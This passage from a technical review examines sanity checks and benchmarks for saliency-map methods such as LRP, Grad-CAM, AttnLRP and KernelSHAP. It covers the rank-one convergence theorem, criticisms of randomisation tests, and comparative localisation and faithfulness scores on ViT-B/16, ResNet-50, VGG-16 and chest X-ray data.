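### The rank-one theorem

Sixt and colleagues found that many LRP maps also fail the test. The z-plus rule gives nearly the same map for a cat and a dog in one photograph even when VGG-16 keeps its trained weights, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues had also seen. The failure therefore can't be an artefact of changing the weights.

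The cause is repeated multiplication. For a given image, the z-plus rule multiplies the relevance in each layer by a matrix of non-negative fractions. Each column shows how one neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To input 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| To input 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Now explain "dog" by starting with a relevance of 10 at neuron 1, and "cat" by starting with 10 at neuron 2.

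| Layers passed | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | 7.2, 2.8 | 5.6, 4.4 |
| 4 | 6.75, 3.25 | 6.50, 3.50 |
| 8 | 6.67, 3.33 | 6.66, 3.34 |

After eight layers, the maps are nearly the same. The product of the matrices is now close to a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. A rank-one matrix turns any starting relevance into the same map, apart from scale and sign. Each map still adds up to 10, so relevance is conserved, but the pixels no longer show which class it came from.

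Each new column of the product mixes the previous columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of directions narrows with every layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. The second condition rules out the identity matrix, which copies each neuron's relevance to a separate input without mixing.

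Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices sized like the layers of VGG-16, the columns were indistinguishable at the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convergence across a whole convolutional map is slower, because a filter mixes only nearby positions. A 1 by 1 filter mixes only the channels at each position, so it can remove class information there without making all the positions alike.

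A negative fraction can break this argument. For example, twice the column (0.8, 0.2) minus the column (0.4, 0.6) is (1.2, −0.2), which lies outside the original range. Negative fractions remove the guarantee of convergence, but a map can still lose the class information. To test this in practice, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass with two random sets of relevance and calculated the cosine similarity between them at each layer. A value of 1 means that the two maps are identical apart from scale.

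| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | Does not converge |
| Z-plus | Converges fastest, along with a few related methods |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | Still converges |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5 and β = 4 | Converges less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

The basic rule does not converge because it is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps keep more information but become noisier. DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation.

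Sarpong and Commey list failing the randomisation test as a common fault of methods with modified backward rules. The table shows why the choice of rule matters. Sixt and colleagues didn't test the gamma rule separately. The theorem doesn't apply to it directly because it keeps some negative fractions, but with a large γ it should still lose much of the information that z-plus loses.

Composites solve only part of the problem. On VGG-16, using the basic rule in the fully connected layers made the maps respond to randomisation. The alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers still converged, so the later layers could change the relative brightness of regions but not the details within them. On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole map.

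The same concern applies to FG-CAM, which uses the z-plus rule to carry a signed map from the last convolutional layer back through earlier layers. The general location of the highlighted regions can depend on the class while their fine detail depends mostly on the image and the early layers. That would fit the earlier finding that finer FG-CAM maps scored no better than coarse ones.

Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients, so its backward pass isn't a fixed product of matrices and it fails for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues cite a separate theoretical analysis indicating that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image.

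### What randomisation leaves unchanged

A good map can also stay partly the same after randomisation. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began with two kinds of test that disagreed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly under randomisation but predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image better than gradients or Integrated Gradients did.

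Part of the problem is the similarity measure. If two patches have the same mean and each has a variance of 1, their SSIM is roughly their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise. A method that produced random numbers would therefore get the best possible score. A low SSIM may result from noise in shattered gradients as well as from sensitivity to the weights.

The choice of correlation also affects the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a more interpretable transformer design and found that rank correlation fell more steeply than ordinary (Pearson) correlation when the classification layer was randomized.

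Binder and colleagues also identify three ways in which a randomised network can resemble the original.

Early layers may not respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake. If those layers keep their trained weights while the layers above them are randomised, the class score cannot depend on the lake, and a correct map leaves it blank both before and after randomisation. The researchers saw this when they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, using an LRP composite to make the maps.

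Residual connections can carry the original computation around a randomised layer. In ResNet-34, randomising one convolution in the last stage left the class scores strongly correlated with their original values. The LRP map barely changed, and only the part that passed through the randomised convolution looked different. A faithful map should change little in this case, because most of the network's computation was intact.

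Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is ten times as strong as those in the other. If the strong group contributes positively, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives only about a 3% chance that the weak group contributes at least as much. Regions that strongly activate the trained layers therefore usually remain bright in the map.

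These arguments support the researchers' conclusion that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. The researchers suggest measuring changes only where the model responds to the input, and leaving out whatever passes through residual connections. Both corrections depend on the architecture, so they would make the test less general. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison test is also imperfect, because blurring parts of an image produces unnatural pictures.

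Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, but their arguments apply to other methods too. These arguments do not refute the rank-one theorem. A network's computation may survive some randomisation, but this can't explain why z-plus gives nearly the same map for a cat and a dog in an unaltered network.

### The task can decide the result

A network with random weights still responds to the image, and sometimes to the right part of it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A map from a random network may mark the digit because nothing else is there, and a map from a trained network should mark it too, so the similarity between the two maps is weak evidence about the method.

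They express this as confounding. The task determines both the images and what the trained network learns, so a test that uses one task may mix up their effects. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network:

| Images | Task | What guided backpropagation showed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them without their bottom half | Decide whether the digit is complete | The maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed |
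| Digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added | Name either the digit or the addition | The map marked whichever object determined the answer |
| Two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon | Name the object from the first of two groups of classes | The trained network's map marked only the espresso |

Ordinary gradient maps also passed. In the last task, maps from a random network and maps from a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet pictures marked both photographs.

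This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the network and does not simply detect edges. But the network that named the espresso never had to identify the baboon, so even its early and intermediate layers may have learned to ignore it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation can separate two classes when the network recognises both. The researchers also give only example maps, without similarity scores.

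Later versions of the test give mixed results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomisation, but cautions that this behaviour depends on how the random weights are chosen. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test to networks that find and label several objects, and singles out the detector EfficientDet-D0 for explanations that pass. Each result applies to a particular combination of method, model and task, so a method that passes on one network may fail on another.

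### Comparing paths instead of maps

A map adds up everything that reaches a pixel, whatever route it took through the network, so two different computations can produce the same map. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes by treating the backward pass as a game.

Two players move a piece from the class score back towards the pixels, one neuron at a time. When the piece crosses a negative weight, the turn passes to the other player. A path counts as evidence for the class if it ends on the first player's turn, and as evidence against the class if it ends on the second player's.

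In the version of the game that gives alpha-beta LRP, the piece moves to a neuron's positive or negative weights with equal probability, and the player then chooses an input. The payoff is the logarithm of that input's contribution, plus a bonus for spreading probability across the inputs. The temperature sets the size of this bonus. At the standard temperature of 1, the best strategy chooses each input with probability proportional to its contribution, so contributions of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and more of the relevance goes to the strongest input.

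Each path also carries a factor of 2α for positive weights or 2β for negative ones. For the neuron used earlier, with contributions of 3, 1 and −1, a relevance of 3, α = 2 and β = 1, this works out as follows:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the path | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Factor | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Player whose turn it is | First | First | Second |
| Relevance | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 |

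The relevances exactly match those from the alpha-beta rule. The paper proves this match for ReLU networks in general, and a related game produces gradients. In a vision transformer, the game holds the attention weights fixed, as Ali and colleagues do.

The paths now form a probability distribution, and the Hellinger distance compares two such distributions. If the trained and randomised networks give a path probabilities of p and q, the distance is

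H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q)),

where the sum covers all paths. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common.

When the researchers randomised networks layer by layer, H rose sharply at the first randomised layer and levelled off near the value for fully random networks. Some maps still resembled the originals after full randomisation. On ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta map with α = 2 and β = 1 had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the correlation for the epsilon rule was 0.341. For individual images, the distance between the paths was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with correlations no larger than 0.19.

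The paper concludes that the backward computation depends on the weights and that this information disappears when the paths are added up into a map. This diagnosis is useful, but H can be large even when the function the network has learned stays the same. Suppose all paths to a pixel run through one of two hidden neurons, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the two neurons, along with all their weights, leaves every class score and the map unchanged, but the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and H is 0.63. Random weights would almost inevitably change the routes through thousands of neurons, so a large H doesn't show that a method explains the learned function well.

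The paper also acknowledges that the maps still fail. A viewer of the ViT-B/16 map sees the part that remained after randomisation, and the difference in the paths helps them only if software displays it in a usable form.

### What a pass or a failure means

Mucsányi and colleagues describe the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should meet. Passing it shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would pass without explaining anything. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that the condition may be too weak to help choose between methods.

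A failure is more informative if the class scores changed substantially and the signed map did not. The map then cannot show what the randomised layers contributed, and an engineer should not use it to look for faults there. It may still be useful for a narrower purpose, such as Sixt and colleagues' example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features can predict the diagnosis. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps made with modified rules represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. If so, their brightness should not be read as a share of the class score.

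A partial similarity such as 0.454 isn't enough to show whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Some of the similarity may come from the photograph, and when only part of the network is random, some may come from the part that is still trained. It would help to report how much the class scores changed and how closely the map resembles the output of a plain edge detector.

A map that is supposed to explain one class can also be checked more simply, without altering the trained network, by comparing the "dog" and "cat" maps for a photograph that contains both animals. If the two maps are the same even though the network clearly distinguishes the animals, the "dog" map is not evidence of what made the network predict "dog".

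## Localisation, faithfulness and stability: how the methods compare

Comparing the "dog" and "cat" maps of one photograph can expose a bad method, but it can't rank the methods that pass this test. To rank those, researchers score maps on localisation (agreement with a human-drawn outline), faithfulness (agreement with what changes the network's output) and stability (how little the map changes when the image changes slightly). The scores often disagree, and a bad map can score well on any one of them.

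### Scoring one small map

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four cells, and each adds a fixed amount to a class score of 10.

| | Head | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the dog's outline | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contribution to the score | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value in the map | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The share of attribution inside the outline is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6. The pointing game checks only the brightest place, which here is the head, and counts a hit because the head is inside the outline. Another measure takes a fixed number of the brightest places and calculates the share that are inside. For the brightest two, the head and the grass, that share is half because the grass is outside.

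Pixel flipping removes the cells from brightest to dimmest and records the score after each step. Here the score falls from 10 to 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the average height of that curve is 3.75. A lower average is better, and the best possible here is 3.25, which would come from removing the body before the grass. The deletion metric works the same way, but usually records the class probability instead of the score.

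Insertion restores the cells in the same order. The score runs 0, 5, 6, 9, 10, with an average of 6.25, and higher is better. The two averages add up to 10 only because each cell's contribution is fixed. In a real network, a cell's effect depends on which other cells are visible, so the two tests can disagree, as they did for gradient maps of the pixels.

The Relevance-CAM tests use average drop, the mean percentage fall in the class probability when only the parts of the picture marked by the map are kept. A rise counts as zero, so if the probability halves in one picture and rises in another, the average drop is 25%.

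Sensitivity to noise measures how much an image's map changes when slight noise is added to the image. If a map with values 4 and 3 changes to 4 and 0, the difference has length 3 and the original map has length 5, so the sensitivity is 3/5 = 0.6.

### How a bad map can score well

Localisation scores are based on the assumption that the network relies on the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the highway, a map that correctly highlights the highway gets a low score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this assumption by covering objects and backgrounds, but their test shows only whether it holds on average.

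The share inside the outline also rewards concentration. Suppose a map gives two cells on the object 3 each and two background cells 2 each, for a share of 0.6. Squaring the values gives 9, 9, 4 and 4, which raises the share to 0.69, even though it keeps the cells in the same order and adds no information about the network. Squaring doesn't change the result of the pointing game, but that result depends only on the location of the peak and leaves out the rest of the map.

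Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion all give the network images unlike any in its training data. When a grey block covers the dog's head, the score may fall because the evidence is gone or because the network was not trained on dogs with grey blocks over them. Cedro and Chlebus note that this makes such tests hard to interpret. Average drop has the same problem. Also, in versions that multiply the image by the map, a map that is bright everywhere leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score of 0%.

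Stability is the easiest of the three measures to score well on without being informative, because a map that always marks the centre of the image never changes. If noise added to the image alters what the network responds to, a correct map should change too, which lowers its stability score.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered the objection about unnatural pictures by retraining the network on them. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

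1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen fraction of the pixels in each image, starting with the brightest in the map, with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Because the new network was trained on images with blank pixels, a fall in accuracy can no longer be explained by the network's unfamiliarity with them. By this measure, many popular methods were no better than choosing pixels at random. Only certain ways of combining the maps from many noisy copies of an image did better.

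ROAR's weakness is that the new network is not the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their faces alone, although their legs would identify them just as well. A correct map marks the face. After step 2 removes it, the new network learns to use the legs, its accuracy stays high, and the correct map appears worthless. The blank pixels can also reveal the class, because the new network can learn to recognise a dog-shaped hole. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the removed pixels held for any network that could learn from the data, rather than what one trained network used.

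### A benchmark on ViT-B/16

*Playing the Network Backward*, which introduced the two-player game that reproduces the alpha-beta rule, also compares many methods on the same images. The images come from 50 ImageNet classes for which the ImageNet-S dataset provides pixel-level outlines. The researchers used 50 images, one per class, to choose two settings for each adjustable method, one for localisation and one for faithfulness. They then scored the methods on 565 other images. The table gives the results for the localisation settings.

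| | Share inside outline | Pointing game | Brightest 1,000 pixels inside | Pixel flipping | Patch removal | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 8.08 | 6.03 | 1.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.537 | 8.06 | 5.25 | 0.21 |
| DAVE | 0.491 | 0.717 | 0.612 | 7.37 | 5.39 | 0.78 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without LRP | 0.533 | 0.743 | 0.649 | 7.62 | 5.10 | 0.53 |
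| Chefer and colleagues, with LRP | 0.615 | 0.878 | 0.782 | 7.60 | 4.91 | 1.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 0.823 | 7.50 | 5.14 | 0.90 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 0.816 | 6.64 | 4.45 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 6.43 | 4.58 | 0.46 |
| Alpha-beta rule, untuned | 0.509 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 6.97 | 4.85 | 0.17 |
| Tuned game | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 7.48 | 5.11 | 0.73 |
| Tuned game, averaged | 0.698 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 7.80 | 5.01 | 0.44 |

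Higher values are better in the first three columns, and lower values are better in the others. Pixel flipping is the average class score as the brightest fifth of the pixels is removed. Patch removal instead removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels until none are left. The last column gives the largest relative change in the map over 50 noisy copies of an image, averaged over 200 of the test images. KernelSHAP, which doesn't use the network's internals, estimates Shapley values by hiding combinations of about 80 image regions.

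The tuned game is the researchers' own method. It starts from the alpha-beta rule and lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.4, which sends more relevance along the strongest paths. It also reduces the weight of tokens whose attention is most sensitive to noise. The averaged version uses a temperature of 0.5 and averages over 50 altered copies of the image, as DAVE does.

The tuned game's lead in the first column is too large to be chance, since its 95% confidence interval is 0.692 to 0.730 and AttnLRP's is 0.628 to 0.660. But part of the lead comes from how concentrated the map is. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.3 concentrated the map further and raised the share inside the outline from 0.691 to 0.723, but it made the ranking of pixels worse, and the fraction of the brightest 1,000 pixels inside the outline fell from 0.812 to 0.746. Concentration can't explain the whole lead, because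 the averaged version also had the highest fraction of the brightest 1,000 pixels inside the outline, although KernelSHAP was not significantly behind.

AttnLRP was best at pixel flipping, and LRP with the gamma rule was best at patch removal. Choosing settings for faithfulness doesn't change the comparison much. The game's pixel flipping score improves from 7.48 to 6.78, but its share inside the outline falls to 0.549. AttnLRP's score improves to 6.12, and its share is still 0.629. With these settings, AttnLRP beats the game on every measure of localisation and faithfulness, while the game remains more stable.

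The untuned alpha-beta rule was the most stable method, followed closely by attention rollout. This stability may not be a strength, because a method that responds weakly to the network will tend to respond weakly to noise as well. When the researchers randomised ViT-B/16, the alpha-beta map kept the most of its original pixel ranking, and rollout gives the same map for every class.

KernelSHAP's pointing-game score of 0.961 is high largely because of ties. The method gives every pixel in a region the same value, so about 1,000 pixels typically tie for brightest, and the software counts a hit if any of them is inside the outline. Drawing one pixel at random from the tied set lowered the score to 0.833. With all the maps averaged over squares of 16 by 16 pixels, LRP with the gamma rule scored highest at 0.968, while AttnLRP scored 0.926 and KernelSHAP 0.903.

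Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE's maps are more stable and more spatially precise than those of existing methods, but in this benchmark AttnLRP beats DAVE in every column. One reason may be that Wróbel and colleagues tested stability by rotating and shifting the picture, while the benchmark adds noise. The settings also differ, because the search on the 50 images selected a version of DAVE without rotation or shifting, which removes the step designed to cancel the patch grid.

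### How far to trust the benchmark

The researchers tested their own method, the game, and tried many more settings for it than for its rivals. On ViT-B/16 they tried 672 settings for the game, compared with 15 for LRP with the gamma rule, 11 for AttnLRP and one for each of the two methods of Chefer and colleagues. They chose the settings using only 50 images, so a larger search was more likely to find a setting that suited those images by luck, though the separate test images guard against counting that luck as a result.

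The benchmark also discards the signs of the maps. If a "dog" map gives the dog +4 and a fence −4, the negative value means that the fence counts against the class. The benchmark treats both values as 4 and gives the map a share of 0.5, the same as if both had been positive. Pixel flipping then removes the fence as early as the dog, which may raise the class score. This puts methods with meaningful negative values at a disadvantage, including the alpha-beta rule and the game built on it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues avoided the problem in their own test by counting only positive relevance.

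The researchers also compared holding the attention weights fixed in the game with letting the ordinary gradient pass through the attention block. With the localisation settings, using the gradient lowered the share inside the outline from 0.711 to 0.624 and improved none of the faithfulness measures. But the researchers had chosen those settings with the weights fixed, and one of them has no effect when the gradient passes through, so the gap may partly reflect tuning. The untuned alpha-beta rule also located objects less well with the gradient, though its fraction of the brightest 1,000 pixels inside the outline fell only from 0.699 to 0.694. These results give some support to fixed weights over plain gradients, but they don't show whether fixed weights are better than AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the softmax by its own rules and performs best at pixel flipping.

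### Convolutional networks

The benchmark repeats the comparison on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with the Grad-CAM family in place of the transformer methods. All the Grad-CAM maps come from the end of the last stage.

| | Share inside outline | Brightest 1,000 pixels inside | Pixel flipping | Patch removal | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | |
| Gradient | 0.481 | 0.568 | 5.91 | 5.03 | 1.45 |
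| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.603 | 0.714 | 5.14 | 4.32 | 1.25 |
| LRP, gamma composite | 0.711 | 0.822 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 0.850 | 6.15 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| LayerCAM | 0.649 | 0.851 | 6.18 | 4.44 | 0.27 |
| Tuned game | 0.719 | 0.760 | 4.70 | 4.05 | 0.80 |
| **VGG-16** | | | | | |
| Gradient | 0.522 | 0.688 | 10.96 | 6.47 | 1.21 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.613 | 0.745 | 8.61 | 5.69 | 1.17 |
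| LRP, gamma composite | 0.601 | 0.704 | 10.07 | 5.01 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.557 | 0.821 | 12.47 | 5.64 | 0.43 |
| LayerCAM | 0.544 | 0.747 | 11.48 | 5.34 | 0.43 |
| Tuned game | 0.685 | 0.673 | 9.64 | 5.63 | 1.35 |

The tuned game again has the highest share inside the outline, but on ResNet-50 its lead over the gamma composite is less than 0.01. On the brightest 1,000 pixels, it does worse than Grad-CAM on both networks, and worse than even the plain gradient on VGG-16.

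Grad-CAM's results depend on what the test removes. It scores worse than the plain gradient on both networks when the test removes single pixels, but clearly better when the test removes whole patches. This is likely because removing pixels in the order given by a smooth map, like Grad-CAM's, first takes out one connected region and leaves the rest of the object intact, while following a speckled map, like the gradient's, scatters holes across the object and damages its texture everywhere. If so, pixel flipping partly measures the damage done by the pattern of holes, regardless of how well the map locates the evidence. LRP's lead is more convincing because one of its rules comes first in both tests on both networks.

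The better methods score almost the same on the pointing game. KernelSHAP scores highest on ResNet-50, at 0.965. LIME, a similar method that fits a simple model to the effects of hiding regions, scores highest on VGG-16, at 0.972. After averaging over 16-by-16-pixel squares, Grad-CAM scores 0.959 on ResNet-50, and LayerCAM and the gamma composite both score 0.958.

### A second set of photographs

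The researchers tested whether the game's settings suited only ImageNet-S by applying them unchanged, again with ViT-B/16, to 2,743 image-class pairs from Pascal VOC 2012. They retuned the other adjustable methods on separate VOC images, so any advantage from tuning went to those methods.

| | Share inside outline | Pointing game | Brightest 1,000 pixels inside | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
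| Gradient | 0.295 | 0.360 | 0.355 | 3.17 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without LRP | 0.355 | 0.712 | 0.548 | 2.63 |
| Chefer and colleagues, with LRP | 0.413 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 2.67 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.403 | 0.591 | 0.545 | 2.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.404 | 0.602 | 0.542 | 2.31 |
| Tuned game | 0.459 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 3.06 |

The game kept its lead in the first column, so luck in the original search can't be the main cause of that lead. AttnLRP kept its lead at pixel flipping, but the order of AttnLRP and the LRP-based method of Chefer and colleagues reversed on the share inside the outline, and Chefer's method moved far ahead in the pointing game. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, because each patch in the map from Chefer's method covers 256 pixels with the same value. On ImageNet-S, choosing one of the tied pixels at random lowered the method's score from 0.878 to 0.784.

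All the shares are lower than on ImageNet-S. VOC pictures often contain several kinds of object, and ViT-B/16 has no score for some VOC classes, so the researchers had to substitute the nearest ImageNet class, such as "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) for "horse". If the horse is grey, its outline may be a poor guide to the evidence for "sorrel".

### Do larger networks give better maps?

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger networks, which usually classify better, also produce maps that fit the objects better. They compared 11 networks, made up of four sizes of ResNet, three of DenseNet, two of ViT, and versions of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 pretrained on other images. They trained each network three times on each of three datasets and made maps with five methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient.

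They scored the maps by the share of brightest pixels, as in their comparison of ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, and by their own measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, which accounts for sign. It averages the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the outline and the fraction of negative attribution that falls outside it. If a map has +4 and −1 inside and +1 and −3 outside, the fractions are 0.8 and 0.75, and the score is 0.775.

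Of 90 comparisons between network sizes within a family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network came first in only 11, and a smaller network matched or beat it in the other 31. Even the significant differences were mostly negligible to small. Pretraining didn't reliably help either. Of 60 comparisons, the pretrained network won 15 and lost or tied 15, and the rest showed no significant difference.

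The conclusion that size doesn't reliably help is sound, but many of these comparisons had little chance of finding an effect. A random map with both signs scores about 0.5 on Dual-Polarity Precision, and almost all the gradient-based maps scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the differences between networks on these maps are mostly noise. Grad-CAM scores varied more. On photographs of pets and X-rays of COVID patients, network size made a significant difference to Grad-CAM in three cases. The largest network came first in two of them, ResNet-101 on pets and DenseNet-201 on COVID, but the smallest ResNet came first on COVID. Three cases are too few to support a trend in either direction.

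Cedro and Chlebus also give a baseline of 0 for maps without negative values, which is too low. A positive map spread evenly over the image scores half the fraction of the image that the outline covers, or about 0.15 for the pets. Grad-CAM therefore does no better than chance on ViT-B/16, where it scores 0.155, but it does better on the pretrained ResNet-50, where it scores 0.225.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

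The third dataset in that study contains X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The networks classified them fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.77 and 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet at most 3.3% of the brightest pixels fell inside the area experts had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues elsewhere in the picture.

They also point out that the marked areas cover only 1.4% of the image on average. A random map would therefore score about 1.4%, and the best maps scored twice that. The task is close to impossible for Grad-CAM, because the average marked area has 709 pixels and one cell of ResNet-50's last stage covers 1,024. A low score could mean either that the network relied on the wrong part of the image or that the map was too coarse to show that it relied on the right part.

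Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and LRP, against radiologists' outlines of the diseased areas. Other radiologists outlined the same X-rays to set a human standard. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small areas and complex shapes, which fits the pneumothorax results. Grad-CAM also did better when the network's confidence was higher.

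This is good evidence against using such a map to show a doctor where the disease is, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the network. The radiologists had to mark the disease, whereas a map should mark whatever the network used, and nobody had established that these were the same.

### Rankings that hold across measures

LRP with the epsilon rule beats the plain gradient on every measure in the 2026 benchmark, for all three networks and both sets of photographs, though only narrowly on stability for VGG-16. The winning settings used an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, so this result does not cover versions with a negligible ε, which reduce to gradient times input in a ReLU network. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP and the gamma rule also beat both the gradient and DAVE on every measure.

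LRP methods rank first in both removal tests for every network and dataset. On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM is more stable than LRP and places more of its brightest pixels on the object. On the same networks, the gamma composite has a larger share of its attribution inside the object's outline and does better than Grad-CAM in both removal tests. These results give some reason to use Grad-CAM for finding the object, and a better reason to use LRP for finding which pixels the score depends on.

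Other rankings change with the measure or the photographs. On ViT-B/16, whether AttnLRP or the gamma rule ranks higher depends on whether the test removes pixels or patches. The methods of Chefer and colleagues score below AttnLRP on most ImageNet-S measures but above it in the pointing game on VOC. The tuned game leads consistently only on the share inside the outline, which favours concentrated maps. The benchmark did not include Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, so its results cannot be used to rank Grad-CAM against AttnLRP for transformers.
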